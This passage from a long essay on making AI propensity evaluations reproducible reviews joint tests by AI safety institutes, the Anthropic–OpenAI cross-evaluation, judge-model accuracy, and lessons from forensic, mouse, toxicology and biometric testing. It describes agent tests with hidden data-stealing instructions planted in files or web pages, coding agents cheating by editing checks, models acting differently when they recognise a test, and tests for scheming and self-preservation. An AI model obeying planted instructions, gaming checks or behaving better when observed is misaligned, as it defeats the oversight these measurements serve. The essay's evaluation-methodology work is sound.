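These spreads illustrate how far apart competent testers can be, but they aren't estimates of reproducibility, which requires every laboratory to use the same method. On SQuAD2.0, the institutes wrote different prompts to see what would happen, and the American team spent extra time optimising its own. The 4.7-point spread therefore includes the effect of the prompts, which a measurand statement would have specified. The 0.9-point spread on GSM8K may be too small, because the teams had already seen one another's results, and people tend to stop looking for mistakes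 once their answers agree.

Three institutes are also too few to estimate the spread between laboratories precisely. If laboratory effects follow a normal distribution, the 95% interval for the initial spread is 1.8 to 21 points on GSM8K and 2.5 to 30 points on SQuAD2.0.

Someone who reads a single institute's report is in the same position as Singapore's readers would have been before the debugging, so 3.4 points is a more relevant warning for them than 0.9. The network drew a similar lesson and suggested that institutes clarify their methods before testing, for example by registering their experiments in advance.

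### One institute runs the tests, many read the results

The second exercise, which the network presented in Paris in February 2025, came closer to measuring propensity. It measured how often two open-weight models, Mistral Large and Gemma 2, gave unacceptable answers to requests involving crime, privacy and copyright, and to attempts to trick them into ignoring their instructions. *Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages* (Vij, Chua and colleagues, 2026) reports that institutes translated over 6,000 prompts to test the models in ten languages.

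Singapore ran the tests in all ten languages. Japan and Australia then repeated the tests in Japanese and Mandarin Chinese, respectively, with the same settings but slightly different hardware or software to run the models. These were proper interlaboratory comparisons, though with only two laboratories for each language. Vij and colleagues don't set the Japanese and Australian scores beside Singapore's, so readers can't tell how well they agreed. Singapore also ran the English tests three times and the Japanese tests twice, and considered the runs consistent enough to use only one for each language. Most languages had only one run.

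In the cybersecurity part of the exercise, the UK institute collected about 130,000 responses to one set of prompts, according to the International Network of AI Safety Institutes' *Improving Methodologies for AI Model Evaluations Across Global Languages* (2025). Because one institute collected them all, they can't reveal a laboratory effect. The members had agreed on the prompts and software beforehand, and found that this saved a lot of time compared with the first exercise.

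The third exercise, which the network published in July 2025, tested agents. Seah, Zheng and colleagues (2026) divide it into two strands in *Advancing Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains*. In the strand on fraud and leaks of sensitive information, Singapore ran two agents through 156 tasks in each of nine languages. Some tasks were openly malicious, such as making a fake identity. In others, the user's request was harmless, but a file or web page contained a hidden instruction to steal data, or the agent could carelessly leak sensitive information.

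The larger agent behaved acceptably in 33% to 57% of tasks, depending on the language, and the smaller one in 14% to 35%. Each figure comes from a single run. With 156 tasks, a rate near 50% has a margin of error of about ±8 points before any laboratory effect is added, so most of the differences between languages with adjacent scores could be due to chance. Seah and colleagues preferred to look for patterns in behaviour rather than rely on exact figures.

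Singapore ran the agents centrally, and the other institutes mainly reviewed transcripts, each in its own languages. The exercise could therefore reveal differences in how institutes score transcripts, but not in how they run the test. Even the scoring differences are hard to separate from differences between the languages, since a different team usually reviewed each one.

Several teams used the same English runs for comparison, but two of them reported different results. Canada's section gives the larger agent a pass rate of 57.1% in English, and France's section gives it 60%. The teams may have treated unclassifiable runs differently. The main analysis counts them in the total, and leaving out about eight of the 156 runs would raise the rate from 57.1% to 60%.

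### Judge models and human reviewers

Both exercises compared judge models with people. In the second, the judge and the human reviewers disagreed on more than 5% of answers in six of the ten languages. The rate was highest in Japanese (18.9%), followed by Telugu (15.0%) and Mandarin Chinese (10.6%). Often the tested model had given a warning followed by the harmful information, and the judge had counted the warning as sufficient.

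A disagreement rate may not show how much the judge distorts the result. Japan's institute published full counts for 400 answers from each model. Its reviewers found 81 of the first model's answers unacceptable, and the judge had passed 40 of those. They found 30 of the second model's answers unacceptable, and the judge had passed 19. The judge did not fail any answers the reviewers had accepted, so it put the rate of unacceptable answers at 10.3% instead of 20.3% for the first model and 2.8% instead of 7.5% for the second.

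The judge needs validating on each kind of model it will score, because a catch rate measured on one model may not be accurate for another. In the Japanese counts, the judge caught 51% of the first model's unacceptable answers but only 37% of the second's. Using the first model's catch rate to correct the judge's rate of unacceptable answers for the second would give 5.4%, still well short of the 7.5% that people found.

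Disagreement was higher for agents. In the third exercise, one judge differed from the reviewers on 15% to 36% of tasks, depending on the language, and the other on 23% to 41%. UK AISI's *International joint testing exercise* gives averages of about 23% and 28%. The two agents together passed about 35% of tasks, so a judge that failed every transcript would have disagreed with the reviewers about 35% of the time.

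Seah and colleagues attribute the increase to the difficulty of judging agents, which is plausible. For example, some agents began a malicious task and then stopped to ask a question. People counted this as partial compliance, while some judges passed it because the agent hadn't finished. But the procedure had also changed. In the second exercise, Japan's reviewers could see the judge's verdict while they worked, which may have drawn them towards it. In the third, the organisers kept the verdicts out of the main annotation sheet. Part of the increase could therefore be disagreement that the earlier procedure had hidden.

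The direction of the errors varied too. In most languages the judges were more lenient than people, but in Mandarin Chinese both were stricter. In Farsi, one judge tended to be more lenient on fraud and stricter on sensitive information. A single correction for leniency would make some of these results worse.

Human reviewers are also an imperfect reference. In the second exercise, Korea's four reviewers often disagreed, and sometimes a reviewer changed their mind on rereading an answer. An English reviewer and a French reviewer reached different verdicts on similar answers about disabling copyright protection, because only the French reviewer thought the answer was detailed enough to act on. The right verdict can also depend on where the reviewer is. Canada's team pointed out that a request for the text of T. S. Eliot's *The Waste Land*, meant as a test of copyright violation, was harmless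 under Canadian law because the copyright had expired there.

Two laboratories could run the same cheating test on the same agent without error and still report different rates because their reviewers interpret the definition of cheating differently. More rollouts wouldn't resolve the difference. The laboratories would have to classify some of the same transcripts, compare their verdicts and rewrite the definition wherever it was ambiguous.

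### Evidence that small changes may not matter

The cybersecurity strand of the third exercise gives some reason for optimism. The UK institute, the EU's AI Office and Australia tested two open-weight models on 119 hacking puzzles from two benchmarks. They first ran a baseline, with ten attempts at each puzzle, to check that their set-ups matched. Then each institute changed different settings. Neither changing the agent's prompt nor removing one of its tools had a statistically significant effect on success.

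The analysis used a beta-binomial model, a type also used to describe differences between laboratories, but it included no term for the institute. A systematic difference between institutes would therefore probably have looked like an effect of the settings they changed. Most settings had no significant effect, so a very large difference between institutes seems unlikely. This evidence is indirect, but it fits the idea that institutes agree better when they align their set-ups first.

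A finding of no significant effect doesn't rule out differences that an evaluator would care about. On the easier benchmark, one model's success rate was 67.5% with the original prompt and about 62% with either of two alternatives. The other model's success rate fell from 56.5% to 50.8% with one of the alternatives. Seah and colleagues acknowledge that the intervals remained wide despite the ten attempts.

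Success rates also don't show changes in behaviour. When the institutes removed the tool for running Python, they left Python itself installed, and the agents learned to start it from the command line. Success declined only slightly, but on the easier benchmark the agents used 13 times as many tokens (the fragments of text that models read and write) in one case and 120 times as many in the other. This strand measured capability, so success was the relevant measure. A propensity test could be more sensitive to the same change, because an agent that has to search for workarounds might well have more opportunities to cheat.

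A Korean experiment in the fraud and leakage strand is closer to a propensity test. Korea's institute ran the larger agent five times at each of 11 temperatures from 0 to 1 and found no significant difference in how often it behaved acceptably. In the cybersecurity strand, however, higher temperatures clearly reduced one model's success. That model is Model E in the detailed results but Model F in both the key findings and UK AISI's summary. Someone probably swapped the labels, which would mislead a reader just as a measurement error would.

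The test environment caused problems. A keyword search found signs of technical faults in 13% of one model's failures and 40% of the other's. In one puzzle, the instructions called a file "encrypt.txt" when its name was "encrypt.py", and Seah and colleagues blame this for four failures in ten attempts. In another, the agent couldn't download a file that a person could open in a browser. That puzzle might have been much easier at an institute with a different network configuration.

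The network does not seem to have run a fourth exercise. UK AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026) describes a meeting in Seoul that coincided with the completion of a guidance document. It also describes plans for more guidance on agents, but it does not mention a new joint test.

### Anthropic and OpenAI test each other's models

In the summer of 2025, Anthropic and OpenAI tested each other's publicly released models for signs of misalignment and published their findings that August. OpenAI tested how well Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4 followed the right instructions when instructions conflicted, resisted attempts to bypass their safeguards, and avoided inventing facts or scheming. Anthropic tested GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, o3 and o4-mini for behaviours including sycophancy, help with misuse and self-preservation. Both companies also tested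 their own models for comparison.

The exercise let each company look for problems that the other's tests might have missed. It could not measure reproducibility, because each company used its own scenarios, definitions of bad behaviour and scoring. If OpenAI had found more scheming in a model than Anthropic had, the cause might have been more tempting scenarios, a broader definition or a real laboratory effect, and there would have been no way to tell which. Agreement would have been just as hard to interpret, since a narrower definition could offset the effect of more tempting scenarios.

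To measure reproducibility, the companies could have exchanged tests. Anthropic would have given OpenAI the protocol for one of its tests, OpenAI would have run it on Claude Opus 4, and the two companies would have compared their rates. This would have compared only two laboratories, but it would have held the method and the model constant.

### A trial of the cheating test

No published exercise has had many laboratories run the same propensity test on the same agent and report their results independently. Such a trial would be feasible for the coding agent, and the joint exercises give a fairly good idea of what could go wrong.

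The organiser should probably start with scoring, which costs little. Every laboratory would receive the same 300 transcripts, about half of them containing cheating, and classify them twice, once with its judge model and once with its reviewers. At 20 minutes per transcript, the reviewing would take each laboratory 100 hours. Any disagreement would come from the judges, the reviewers or the definition of cheating, because no laboratory would have run an agent. If the disagreement was large, the organiser would need to fix the definition before spending money on rollouts.

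The laboratories would then run the agents themselves. They would all need identical frozen weights, and the organiser could publish a checksum so that each could confirm it had the right files. The organiser would also need to specify the numerical precision and the software that runs the model, because the same model can score differently on different hosts. In an example from *IBIB* (2026), a protocol for measuring business AI systems, one model scored 26, 62 and 68 on the same 128 tasks when hosted by three companies. The first two hosts failed the protocol's final checks, and each score comes from a single run, so these differences may be unusually large.

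The written protocol would also have to settle several details that caused trouble in the joint exercises:

- the maximum length of the agent's reasoning and output, and how the software extracts the result
- all the sampling settings, since the two cybersecurity models differed in more than temperature
- the agent's tools and whether it can reach the internet
- what to do with rollouts that crash or that nobody can classify
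- the version of the judge model and its exact prompt

It's harder to decide how much else to fix. If the organiser sent out one sealed software package that does everything, the results would probably agree very well, but that would mostly show that eight laboratories can run the same program. Any fault in the program, like the one in Singapore's GSM8K run, would affect them all. A better trial would have two parts. In the first, the laboratories would use the organiser's package, and in the second, they would write their own software for running and scoring the test from the written protocol. If the rates agreed in the first part but not in the second, the protocol would be missing something important.

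Chemists' organisations have agreed that a trial of this kind should normally include at least eight laboratories and five materials. Eight laboratories still give only a rough estimate of the spread between laboratories, with a 95% interval from about 0.7 to 2 times the observed value. For the materials, the organiser could use three ordinary agents with different cheating rates, one of them twice under different names, and the agent described earlier whose random switch sets its cheating rate. The repeated agent would show how consistent each laboratory is when it doesn't know it is repeating a test, provided the organiser altered the files enough to change the checksum.

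Before the real test, each laboratory should run a practice agent whose results the organiser has already published, and use that run for the kind of debugging that the three institutes did on GSM8K. After the real test, each laboratory would send its rates, uncertainties and raw data by a deadline to the organiser, who would open nothing until every laboratory had submitted. Otherwise only laboratories with unusual results would have a reason to look for mistakes, and they could keep looking until they matched the others.

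Models with closed weights are harder to include. The laboratories could all test the same dated version through the developer's servers in the same week, while the organiser repeated a few scenarios at the start and end to check that nothing had changed. *Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations* (Isaac, Messing and Lum, 2026) describes a Google DeepMind pilot that tests proprietary models in cryptographically secure environments. Several laboratories might be able to use such an environment without receiving the weights. *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (AI Evaluator Forum, 2026), an open letter with more than 100 signatories, asks AI companies to take in several evaluation organisations and let them share how their conclusions differ. Those differences would be much easier to interpret if the organisations also ran one common test.

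### Scoring the laboratories

Chemists run proficiency tests all the time, so the rules already exist. ISO/IEC 17043 covers the organiser's duties, such as checking that the items are uniform and stable and guarding against collusion. ISO 13528 covers the statistics. The usual measure is the z-score:

$$z=\frac{x-x_{pt}}{\sigma_{pt}}$$

Here $x$ is the laboratory's result, $x_{pt}$ is the assigned value, the best available estimate of the right answer, and $\sigma_{pt}$ is the standard deviation the organiser considers acceptable. A score between −2 and 2 is satisfactory. A score between 2 and 3 in either direction is a warning, and a score beyond 3 calls for action.

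Suppose eight laboratories submit cheating rates of 4.2%, 4.9%, 5.4%, 5.8%, 6.2%, 6.5%, 7.4% and 12.6% for one ordinary agent. (These numbers are invented too.) No one knows the true rate, so the organiser uses a consensus of the results, here the median of 6.0%. If the organiser has decided in advance that a standard deviation of 2 points is acceptable, the lowest result has a z-score of −0.9. The highest has a z-score of 3.3, so the laboratory that reported 12.6% has to find out what went wrong.

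The organiser has to choose the 2 points before seeing the results. If it instead used the plain mean and standard deviation of the eight submitted rates, the last laboratory would score only 2.3, because its own extreme result would raise both. With eight laboratories, a score calculated this way cannot exceed about 2.5, so no laboratory could reach the action limit, however wrong its result was.

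The acceptable spread also determines how many rollouts the laboratories need. A common rule in proficiency testing is that random variation within a laboratory should be no more than 0.3 times $\sigma_{pt}$, which is 0.6 points here. With the 40 scenarios and the correlation of 0.3 from the earlier example, 30 rollouts of each scenario would be enough, or 1,200 rollouts per agent and 6,000 per laboratory for all five items. The consensus value has to be about as precise, and with these eight results its standard uncertainty would be just under 0.6 points.

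A fixed spread of 2 points would be a poor choice when cheating is rare. If the assigned value were 0.5%, a laboratory that reported 4%, eight times that value, would still get a satisfactory score of 1.75. *Evaluation Cards* (2026), a proposal for reporting AI evaluations, has a similar weakness because it flags scores from different organisations only if they differ by more than 5% of the scale. This rule would have flagged both large gaps between the government institutes, but it would treat cheating rates of 0.5% and 5% as comparable. Evaluators could tie the acceptable spread to the cheating rate, as chemists usually tie it to the concentration.

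A second score, zeta, tests whether a laboratory's stated uncertainty is realistic. It divides the same difference by the combined standard uncertainty of the laboratory's result and the assigned value. Suppose the laboratory that reported 4.2% had counted only the randomness in its own rollouts, about 0.5 points. Its z-score would still be acceptable, because its rate was close enough to the others, but its zeta score would be −2.4, a warning that its error bar was too narrow. Evaluators who leave the laboratory effect out of their uncertainty budgets would tend to fail in this way.

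Good scores wouldn't prove that the consensus was right, because evaluation awareness could lower all eight laboratories' rates together.

The trial would also supply the between-laboratory component missing from the uncertainty budget, which is about 2.5 points with the eighth laboratory's result and about 0.9 without it. Choosing between them is much like choosing between the GSM8K spreads before and after debugging. If the laboratory finds a definite mistake, the organiser can reasonably use 0.9 to describe the method when laboratories apply it correctly. But a customer who had picked one of the eight laboratories at random would have had a one-in-eight chance of receiving the 12.6% result.

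## What accreditation did for other hard-to-measure fields

Crime laboratories were passing proficiency tests long before anyone had properly measured how often their methods gave wrong answers. Firearms examiners, for example, compare microscopic marks on bullets or cartridge cases to decide whether the same gun fired them. They use their own judgement to report an identification, an elimination or an inconclusive result, much as a judge model or a human reviewer decides whether a transcript contains cheating.

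### Forensic methods without measured error rates

By 2014 about 88% of publicly funded crime laboratories in the United States held some form of accreditation, according to the Bureau of Justice Statistics. Yet a review for Congress had concluded in 2009 that prosecutors were presenting much forensic evidence, including firearms and bitemark identifications, without meaningful scientific validation. President Obama then asked the President's Council of Advisors on Science and Technology (PCAST) what else could be done, and PCAST responded with *Forensic Science in Criminal Courts* (2016).

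The report distinguishes foundational validity from validity as applied. A method has foundational validity if empirical studies have shown that it is repeatable, reproducible and accurate, at measured levels that suit the intended use. It has validity as applied if the examiner can use it reliably, did so in the case at hand, and claims no more accuracy in testimony than the studies found.

Foundational validity is close to what ISO/IEC 17025 calls validation, and validity as applied includes verification. But PCAST calls for several separate groups to test the method, whereas a single laboratory can meet the standard's validation clause by itself. PCAST also says that accreditation, proficiency testing and professional experience can't substitute for evidence of validity.

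Accredited laboratories can use a method without knowing whether it works, even though the standard requires validation. This is probably because the standard leaves the extent of validation to be judged case by case, and the assessors who judge it often come from the same profession as the laboratory's staff. The written criterion of the Association of Firearm and Tool Mark Examiners shows how a laboratory can follow a procedure faithfully and still not learn whether it works. An examiner may identify a gun if the marks are in "sufficient agreement", and agreement is sufficient if the examiner is convinced that a different gun is extremely unlikely to have made them. PCAST calls this circular. A prompt that tells a judge model to flag "clear cases of cheating" has much the same defect.

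### What the black-box studies found

When a method depends on judgement, PCAST accepts only black-box studies as evidence. In these studies, many examiners each make many independent comparisons, and an organiser who knows the right answers counts the errors. The table shows false identifications as a share of the conclusive answers on items that did not match. The last column shows the upper 95% confidence bound on that share.

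| Study | Design | False identifications | Estimated rate | Could be as high as |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fingerprints, FBI (2011) | Black-box | 6 of 3,628 | 1 in 604 | 1 in 306 |
| Fingerprints, Miami-Dade police (2014) | Black-box | 42 of 995 | 1 in 24 | 1 in 18 |
| Firearms, four older studies combined | Right gun always among the options | 2 of 10,207 | 1 in 5,103 | 1 in 1,612 |
| Firearms, Miami-Dade police (2013) | Right gun sometimes missing | 4 of 192 | 1 in 48 | 1 in 19 |
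| Firearms, Ames Laboratory (2014) | Black-box | 22 of 1,443 | 1 in 66 | 1 in 46 |

The older firearms studies gave error rates about 100 times too low because the right gun was always among the options, so an examiner could pick the closest match. In a real case the right gun may be missing. An evaluator would make the same mistake by validating a judge model on pairs of transcripts, exactly one of which contains cheating, and asking the judge which one it is.

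The error rate in the Miami-Dade fingerprint study was 25 times the rate in the FBI study. The Miami-Dade team suspected that 35 of the 42 errors in its study were clerical. Leaving them out would lower the rate to 1 in 137, still more than four times the FBI's, and PCAST objects to removing errors after the fact. The FBI had also chosen non-matching prints that looked alike, which should have made its test harder. Neither study's result would have been a good predictor of the other's.

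PCAST concluded that fingerprint comparison was foundationally valid, though its error rate was higher than jurors were likely to expect. Firearms comparison did not meet that standard because only one suitable study existed. Bitemark comparison was far from valid, with false identifications typically above 10%.

DNA analysis also started badly. When courts first heard DNA evidence in the late 1980s, laboratories had no validated rules for deciding whether two profiles matched. A New York court excluded such evidence in a 1989 ruling, and scientists then developed the rules. PCAST considers DNA analysis foundationally valid for samples from one person and simple mixtures from two, because researchers can test each step separately and calculate the probability of a chance match from population data. AI evaluators could follow this example wherever a program can do the scoring. For instance,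 a program that compares files before and after a rollout can establish whether the agent edited the checks, which leaves less for the judge model to score.

### The replies from forensic bodies

On the day the report came out, the Justice Department objected that the council had overlooked many published studies that seemed to meet the report's criteria. The council invited the department and others to name them, and considered more than 400 papers cited by 26 respondents. In late December the department told the council that it had no more studies to offer, according to PCAST (2017), an addendum to the report.

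A US standards committee for fingerprint work agreed that black-box studies were necessary, but worried that they would take money from research into how examiners reach decisions and from developing objective methods. PCAST largely accepted this concern for fingerprints, whose error rates researchers had already measured, but not for methods that examiners were using in court without such measurements.

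In a January 2021 statement, the Justice Department raised more basic objections. It argued that pattern comparison is not metrology, because examiners compare features by eye and report their conclusions in words. It also argued that there is no single way to validate a method and that no single error rate applies to all laboratories, examiners and cases. Democracy Forward's *Request for Correction Under the Information Quality Act* (2021), written for the Union of Concerned Scientists, asked the department to retract the statement.

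Error rates vary between examiners. In the Ames study, five of the 218 examiners made 20 of the 22 false identifications. This variation is a reason to measure more examiners, and it doesn't justify measuring none. It also doesn't matter much whether the work counts as metrology, since researchers can still count how often a verdict given in words is wrong. AI evaluators may hear similar arguments against measuring the error rates of judge models, and the same answer would apply.

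### Inconclusive answers

The Ames study's error rate of 1 in 66 leaves out the third of examiners' answers that were inconclusive. When the cartridge cases came from different guns, examiners reported 1,421 eliminations, 735 inconclusive results and 22 identifications. The 22 identifications were errors, and they make up 1.5% of the conclusive answers and 1.0% of all answers. If inconclusive answers also count as errors, the rate is 35%.

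*Accuracy of comparison decisions by forensic firearms examiners*, a larger study of 173 examiners and 8,640 comparisons, reported false identification rates of 0.656% for bullets and 0.93% for cartridge cases. *A call for open science in forensics*, which refers to the study as Ames II, points out that examiners called well over 40% of the comparisons inconclusive. *Shining a Light on Forensic Black-Box Studies* (2022) found that studies of this kind rely on volunteers and ignore missing answers, which in some cases makes the error rates look too low. In *Methodological Problems in Every Black-Box Study of Forensic Firearm Comparisons* (2024), a group of statisticians concluded that every study they had found was so seriously flawed that the error rates remain unknown.

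Evaluators have their own inconclusive results, such as rollouts that crash or that the judge can't classify. Suppose a judge marks 60 of 1,000 rollouts as cheating and can't classify another 200. The cheating rate among the classified rollouts is 7.5%, but the rate among all of them could be anywhere from 6% to 26%, even if the judge makes no mistakes. An evaluator should therefore publish all the counts.

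Experts also sometimes change their own decisions when they see the same evidence again. *Repeatability and Reproducibility of Decisions by Latent Fingerprint Examiners* (Ulery, Hicklin and colleagues, 2012) reports a test in which 72 examiners were given some of the same prints again after about seven months. They repeated 89.1% of their identifications and 90.1% of their exclusions, and most of the changed decisions became inconclusive. Evaluators who use human reviewers as the reference for a judge model should probably expect similar inconsistency, and could measure it by having the reviewers judge some transcripts again months later.

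### Easy tests and hidden tests

Forensic laboratories must give their staff regular proficiency tests to keep their accreditation. *Assessing the foundations of forensic identification evidence* (Scurich and Albright, 2026) reports that error rates on the main commercial tests for firearms examiners are generally 1% or less. But the provider typically designs the tests to be fairly easy for a competent examiner, and its president has acknowledged commercial pressure to make them easier.

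In 2023 one of these tests turned out to be hard. Examiners had to decide whether any of four bullets came from a known gun, and none did. One bullet came from a plainly different type of gun, and 98% of examiners eliminated it. On the other three, 19.2% of the answers were false identifications. Counting only conclusive answers, as in the table above, raises the rate to 37%. The firearms examiners' association investigated and found no swapped samples, so the mistakes were made by the examiners.

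The same gun had fired all three bullets, so the result doesn't mean that firearms examiners are wrong a fifth of the time in real cases. The test was in effect one difficult comparison repeated three times, much like 1,000 rollouts of a single tempting scenario. Still, years of easy tests had not revealed that competent examiners could do so badly. A proficiency test for AI evaluators would be similarly uninformative if every transcript contained either blatant cheating or none.

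From December 2015, the Houston Forensic Science Center slipped mock cases into its examiners' routine work without identifying them as tests. *Blind testing in firearms* (Neuman, Hundl and colleagues, 2022) reported no unsatisfactory results in 51 cases containing 570 determinations. However, 40.3% of the comparisons with a definite right answer came back inconclusive, partly because some of the evidence was poor.

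Examiners who recognised a mock case received a gift card, while those who wrongly suspected a real one paid the director a dollar. One examiner recognised a test because the gun smelled too old. A 2025 reanalysis found that examiners who had spotted a test were 43.5% more likely to call a comparison inconclusive, according to Undark's *Rifling Through the Evidence* (2026). Other researchers dispute the finding, and the journal opened an investigation. Even if the finding holds, the size of the effect is very uncertain because only three of the 11 examiners had spotted a test.

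This resembles evaluation awareness in people, but the examiners in Houston were the laboratory's measuring instruments, so their AI counterpart is the judge model. An evaluator can easily hide a test from the judge by using blind samples. Hiding one from a coding agent is much harder because the agent, unlike the bullets, can recognise a test.

Forensic researchers can fire a gun themselves and know which gun the bullet came from, yet their field went for decades without measuring its errors properly. AI evaluators have no comparable way to know an agent's true cheating rate, so they could more easily go on using a method that doesn't work.

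### The same mice in three laboratories

Studies of genes and behaviour often compare strains of mice, usually in a single laboratory. Crabbe, Wahlsten and Dudek (1999), in *Genetics of mouse behavior*, tested whether the results would hold elsewhere. Laboratories in Portland, Edmonton and Albany tested the same eight strains at the same time. They matched their equipment, their protocols and many details of the mice's environment. The six tests covered activity in an open space, anxiety in a raised maze, balance on a rotating rod, swimming to a visible platform, the response to cocaine, and preference for alcohol over water.

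The strains differed markedly in all six behaviours. Results also differed systematically between laboratories, and in some tests the size of the strain differences depended on the laboratory. MacKay and Anholt (2007) list general activity, the response to cocaine and behaviour in the maze as measures where this happened. Strain differences in alcohol preference were more consistent.

In the mouse results, the differences between strains changed from one laboratory to another. The University of Alberta's *Mouse Behaviour* reports that researchers had sometimes assumed a different laboratory would shift all the scores together and leave those differences intact. If cheating tests behaved like the mouse tests, two agents that scored 4% and 6% in one laboratory might score 7% and 5% in another, and customers could not rely on the comparison. They still could if the second laboratory found 7%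 and 9%, because both scores would have risen by the same amount. When the difference between agents depends on the laboratory, statisticians call it an interaction, and an organiser can detect it only by sending several agents to every laboratory.

Crabbe's team could not fully explain the differences. One unmatched detail was that the experimenter in Edmonton, who was allergic to mice, wore a respirator. In his *Plenary Lecture* (National Research Council, 2004), Crabbe emphasised that such interactions occur even when nobody can identify the exact environmental cause.

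Later work by Wahlsten and others was more reassuring. It compared strains across laboratories and decades and found that the main differences persisted. MacKay and Anholt report that the interactions averaged 17% of the size of the main strain effects for activity and 18% for alcohol preference. Large differences between strains were therefore fairly reliable, while small ones could depend on where they were measured.

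### Can standardisation make reproducibility worse?

In 2000 Hanno Würbel, who studies animal behaviour and welfare, argued that stricter standardisation, the obvious response to the mouse results, could backfire. Making a laboratory's animals and conditions as uniform as possible reduces the scatter in its results, so it can detect smaller effects. But some of those effects may exist only under that laboratory's conditions. Another laboratory that standardises just as strictly around different conditions may find something else, and both will be confident in their results. Würbel called this the standardisation fallacy and recommended deliberately varying the conditions within each laboratory.

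In a 2011 trial in six laboratories, Würbel and others varied the age of the mice and the furnishing of their cages. The results became slightly more consistent, but the effect was too weak to overcome the large differences between laboratories. Deliberately varying conditions may still be the right idea, since these two factors are probably a small part of what differs between laboratories.

*Genotype-environment interactions in mouse behavior* (2005) treats the laboratories in a study as a random sample of all possible laboratories. A difference between mouse strains counts as established only if it is large compared with how much it varies from one laboratory to another. Researchers who apply this rule will miss some real differences, but the ones they report are more likely to hold in other laboratories.

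An evaluator could adopt Würbel's recommendation without adding rollouts, by replacing 1,000 rollouts in one scaffold with 200 in each of five versions that differ in tool names, wording and time limits. The stated uncertainty would then include the spread between versions. The measurand would also have to change, from the cheating rate in one named scaffold to the average rate across a described family of scaffolds.

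AI evaluators have an easier task in one respect than laboratories that test mice. Two laboratories can test identical copies of an agent, so differences between the test items can't explain why their results disagree. Mice of the same strain still differ from one another, and a mouse remembers earlier tests.

Physical test results can also vary widely between laboratories. In *How reproducible are methods to measure the dynamic viscoelastic properties* (Bonfiglio, Pompoli and colleagues, 2018), 14 laboratories measured the stiffness of five sound-absorbing materials, including foam, glass wool and felt. The reproducibility standard deviation for stiffness ranged from 29% to 71% of the mean, depending on the material. For the loss factor, which describes how well a material damps vibration, it ranged from 14% to 69%. The laboratories used their usual methods, and some of the materials were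 uneven, so these figures, like the AI institutes' scores, don't describe the precision of any single method.

### Replacing a rabbit test

Toxicologists have a more orderly way to establish that a new test works. Since the 1940s, they had tested chemicals for skin irritation by putting them on shaved rabbits. EpiSkin, one of the proposed replacements, uses a thin layer of human skin cells grown in a dish. A technician applies the chemical for 15 minutes, rinses it off, waits 42 hours and uses a dye to measure how many cells have survived. If half or fewer survive, the chemical counts as an irritant.

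The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) publishes guidelines for such tests, and its 2005 guidance on validation calls for evidence on both reliability and relevance. The developers first define the method and show that one laboratory can repeat its own results. Other laboratories then learn the method, and an organiser sends them all the same chemicals under code numbers, so that nobody can adjust a result towards the expected answer. The organiser then compares the results with reference data and describes the kinds of chemical for which the method works.

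The European Commission's centre for alternatives to animal testing began preliminary trials of several skin tests in 1999. In the main study, three laboratories tested EpiSkin, a skin model, on 58 chemicals, 25 of which had irritated rabbits. It identified 75% of the irritants and cleared 81% of the non-irritants. EpiDerm, a similar model, identified only 57% of the irritants, and its developers had to improve the procedure before it could fully replace the rabbit test. The centre's scientific committee endorsed EpiSkin in 2007, and the OECD adopted a guideline in 2010, about 11 years after the preliminary trials began.

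Despite the long process, the 75% figure has a margin of error of about 17 percentage points because it is based on only 25 irritants. It also measures agreement with results from rabbits, whose skin doesn't always react as human skin does. Validating a judge model against human reviewers has the same limitation.

Under an OECD agreement, member countries accept one another's safety data if a laboratory has followed an OECD guideline and complied with Good Laboratory Practice, a system of quality rules and government inspections separate from ISO/IEC 17025. Toxicology inspectors therefore check how well laboratories carry out a method whose performance researchers have already measured, whereas firearms laboratories were inspected long before researchers measured how well their methods performed.

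Eleven years would be far too long for an AI test, because developers replace their models within months, whereas chemicals stay the same. The OECD's process for approving similar methods may be more useful to evaluators. Once it had accepted the first skin model, makers of new ones could qualify them by testing a standard set of 20 reference chemicals instead of repeating the whole study. Evaluators could likewise require any new judge model to pass a test on a fixed set of classified transcripts.

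### Spoofing attacks on biometric systems

An attacker can try to fool a face-recognition system by holding up a photograph, wearing a mask or feeding a fake video directly into the software. Attackers change their methods when the old ones stop working, so a test of known attacks may soon be out of date. Laboratories can still be accredited for such tests. Biometric Update's *CLR Labs wins ISO 17025 accreditation for biometrics testing across EU* reports that COFRAC, the French accreditation body, accredited Cabinet Louis Reynaud (CLR Labs) for them in 2026. The company describes itself as the first biometric laboratory in Europe to receive this accreditation from a European national body.

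The laboratory's scope of accreditation lists the standards it applies, including ISO/IEC 30107-3, which covers testing biometric systems against fake faces and fingerprints. That standard groups attacks into species, such as printed photographs or silicone masks made to one recipe. For each species, the laboratory reports the share of attacks that the system classified as genuine. It also reports how often the system rejected genuine users, because a system could stop every attack by rejecting everyone.

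The standard summarises results across several species by the worst result, not the average. Suppose a laboratory tries six species 150 times each, and five never succeed while the sixth succeeds 45 times. The average success rate is 5%, but an attacker who learns about the sixth species will use only that one and succeed 30% of the time. Under ISO/IEC 19989-3, a related standard in CLR Labs' scope, evaluators grade attacks by the time, skill, knowledge and equipment they require, so they can report how much effort the system withstood.

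None of this lets a customer predict how well a new attack would work. If 150 attacks of one species all fail, that species probably succeeds less than 2% of the time, but the result doesn't apply to species that the laboratory didn't try. For instance, a system that detects masks may not detect fake video fed into the software, which European standards writers had to cover in a separate specification. A low success rate may also mean that the laboratory makes poor masks. Accreditation helps with this problem because assessors examine the staff's competence.

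AI evaluators could copy the reporting format. An agent that cheats in 6% of rollouts overall might cheat in 40% of rollouts where the task is impossible, and a customer with many impossible tasks needs the 40% figure. The average is still useful for a cheating test, because most customers aren't looking for the situation where their agent behaves worst.

Biometric testers can also search freely for a successful attack, because their job is to find one and a face-recognition system doesn't behave better when it is being tested. An AI evaluator who searched in the same way might find an important weakness, but wouldn't get a meaningful cheating rate.

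## Whether independent evaluators have the access, independence and resources

A biometric laboratory can store a face scanner after testing it and attack the same scanner again a year later. An evaluator usually can't retest a hosted coding agent this way, because it runs on the developer's servers and the developer decides how long to keep it there.

### Control of the test item

Clause 7.4 of ISO/IEC 17025 requires a laboratory to identify its test items clearly and protect them from loss, damage and deterioration. Clause 7.5 requires records that would, if possible, let someone repeat the test under nearly the same conditions. A water laboratory can meet both requirements with a labelled bottle, a refrigerator and careful notes. An evaluator testing a hosted model would need a frozen version of the model, complete logs and continued access.

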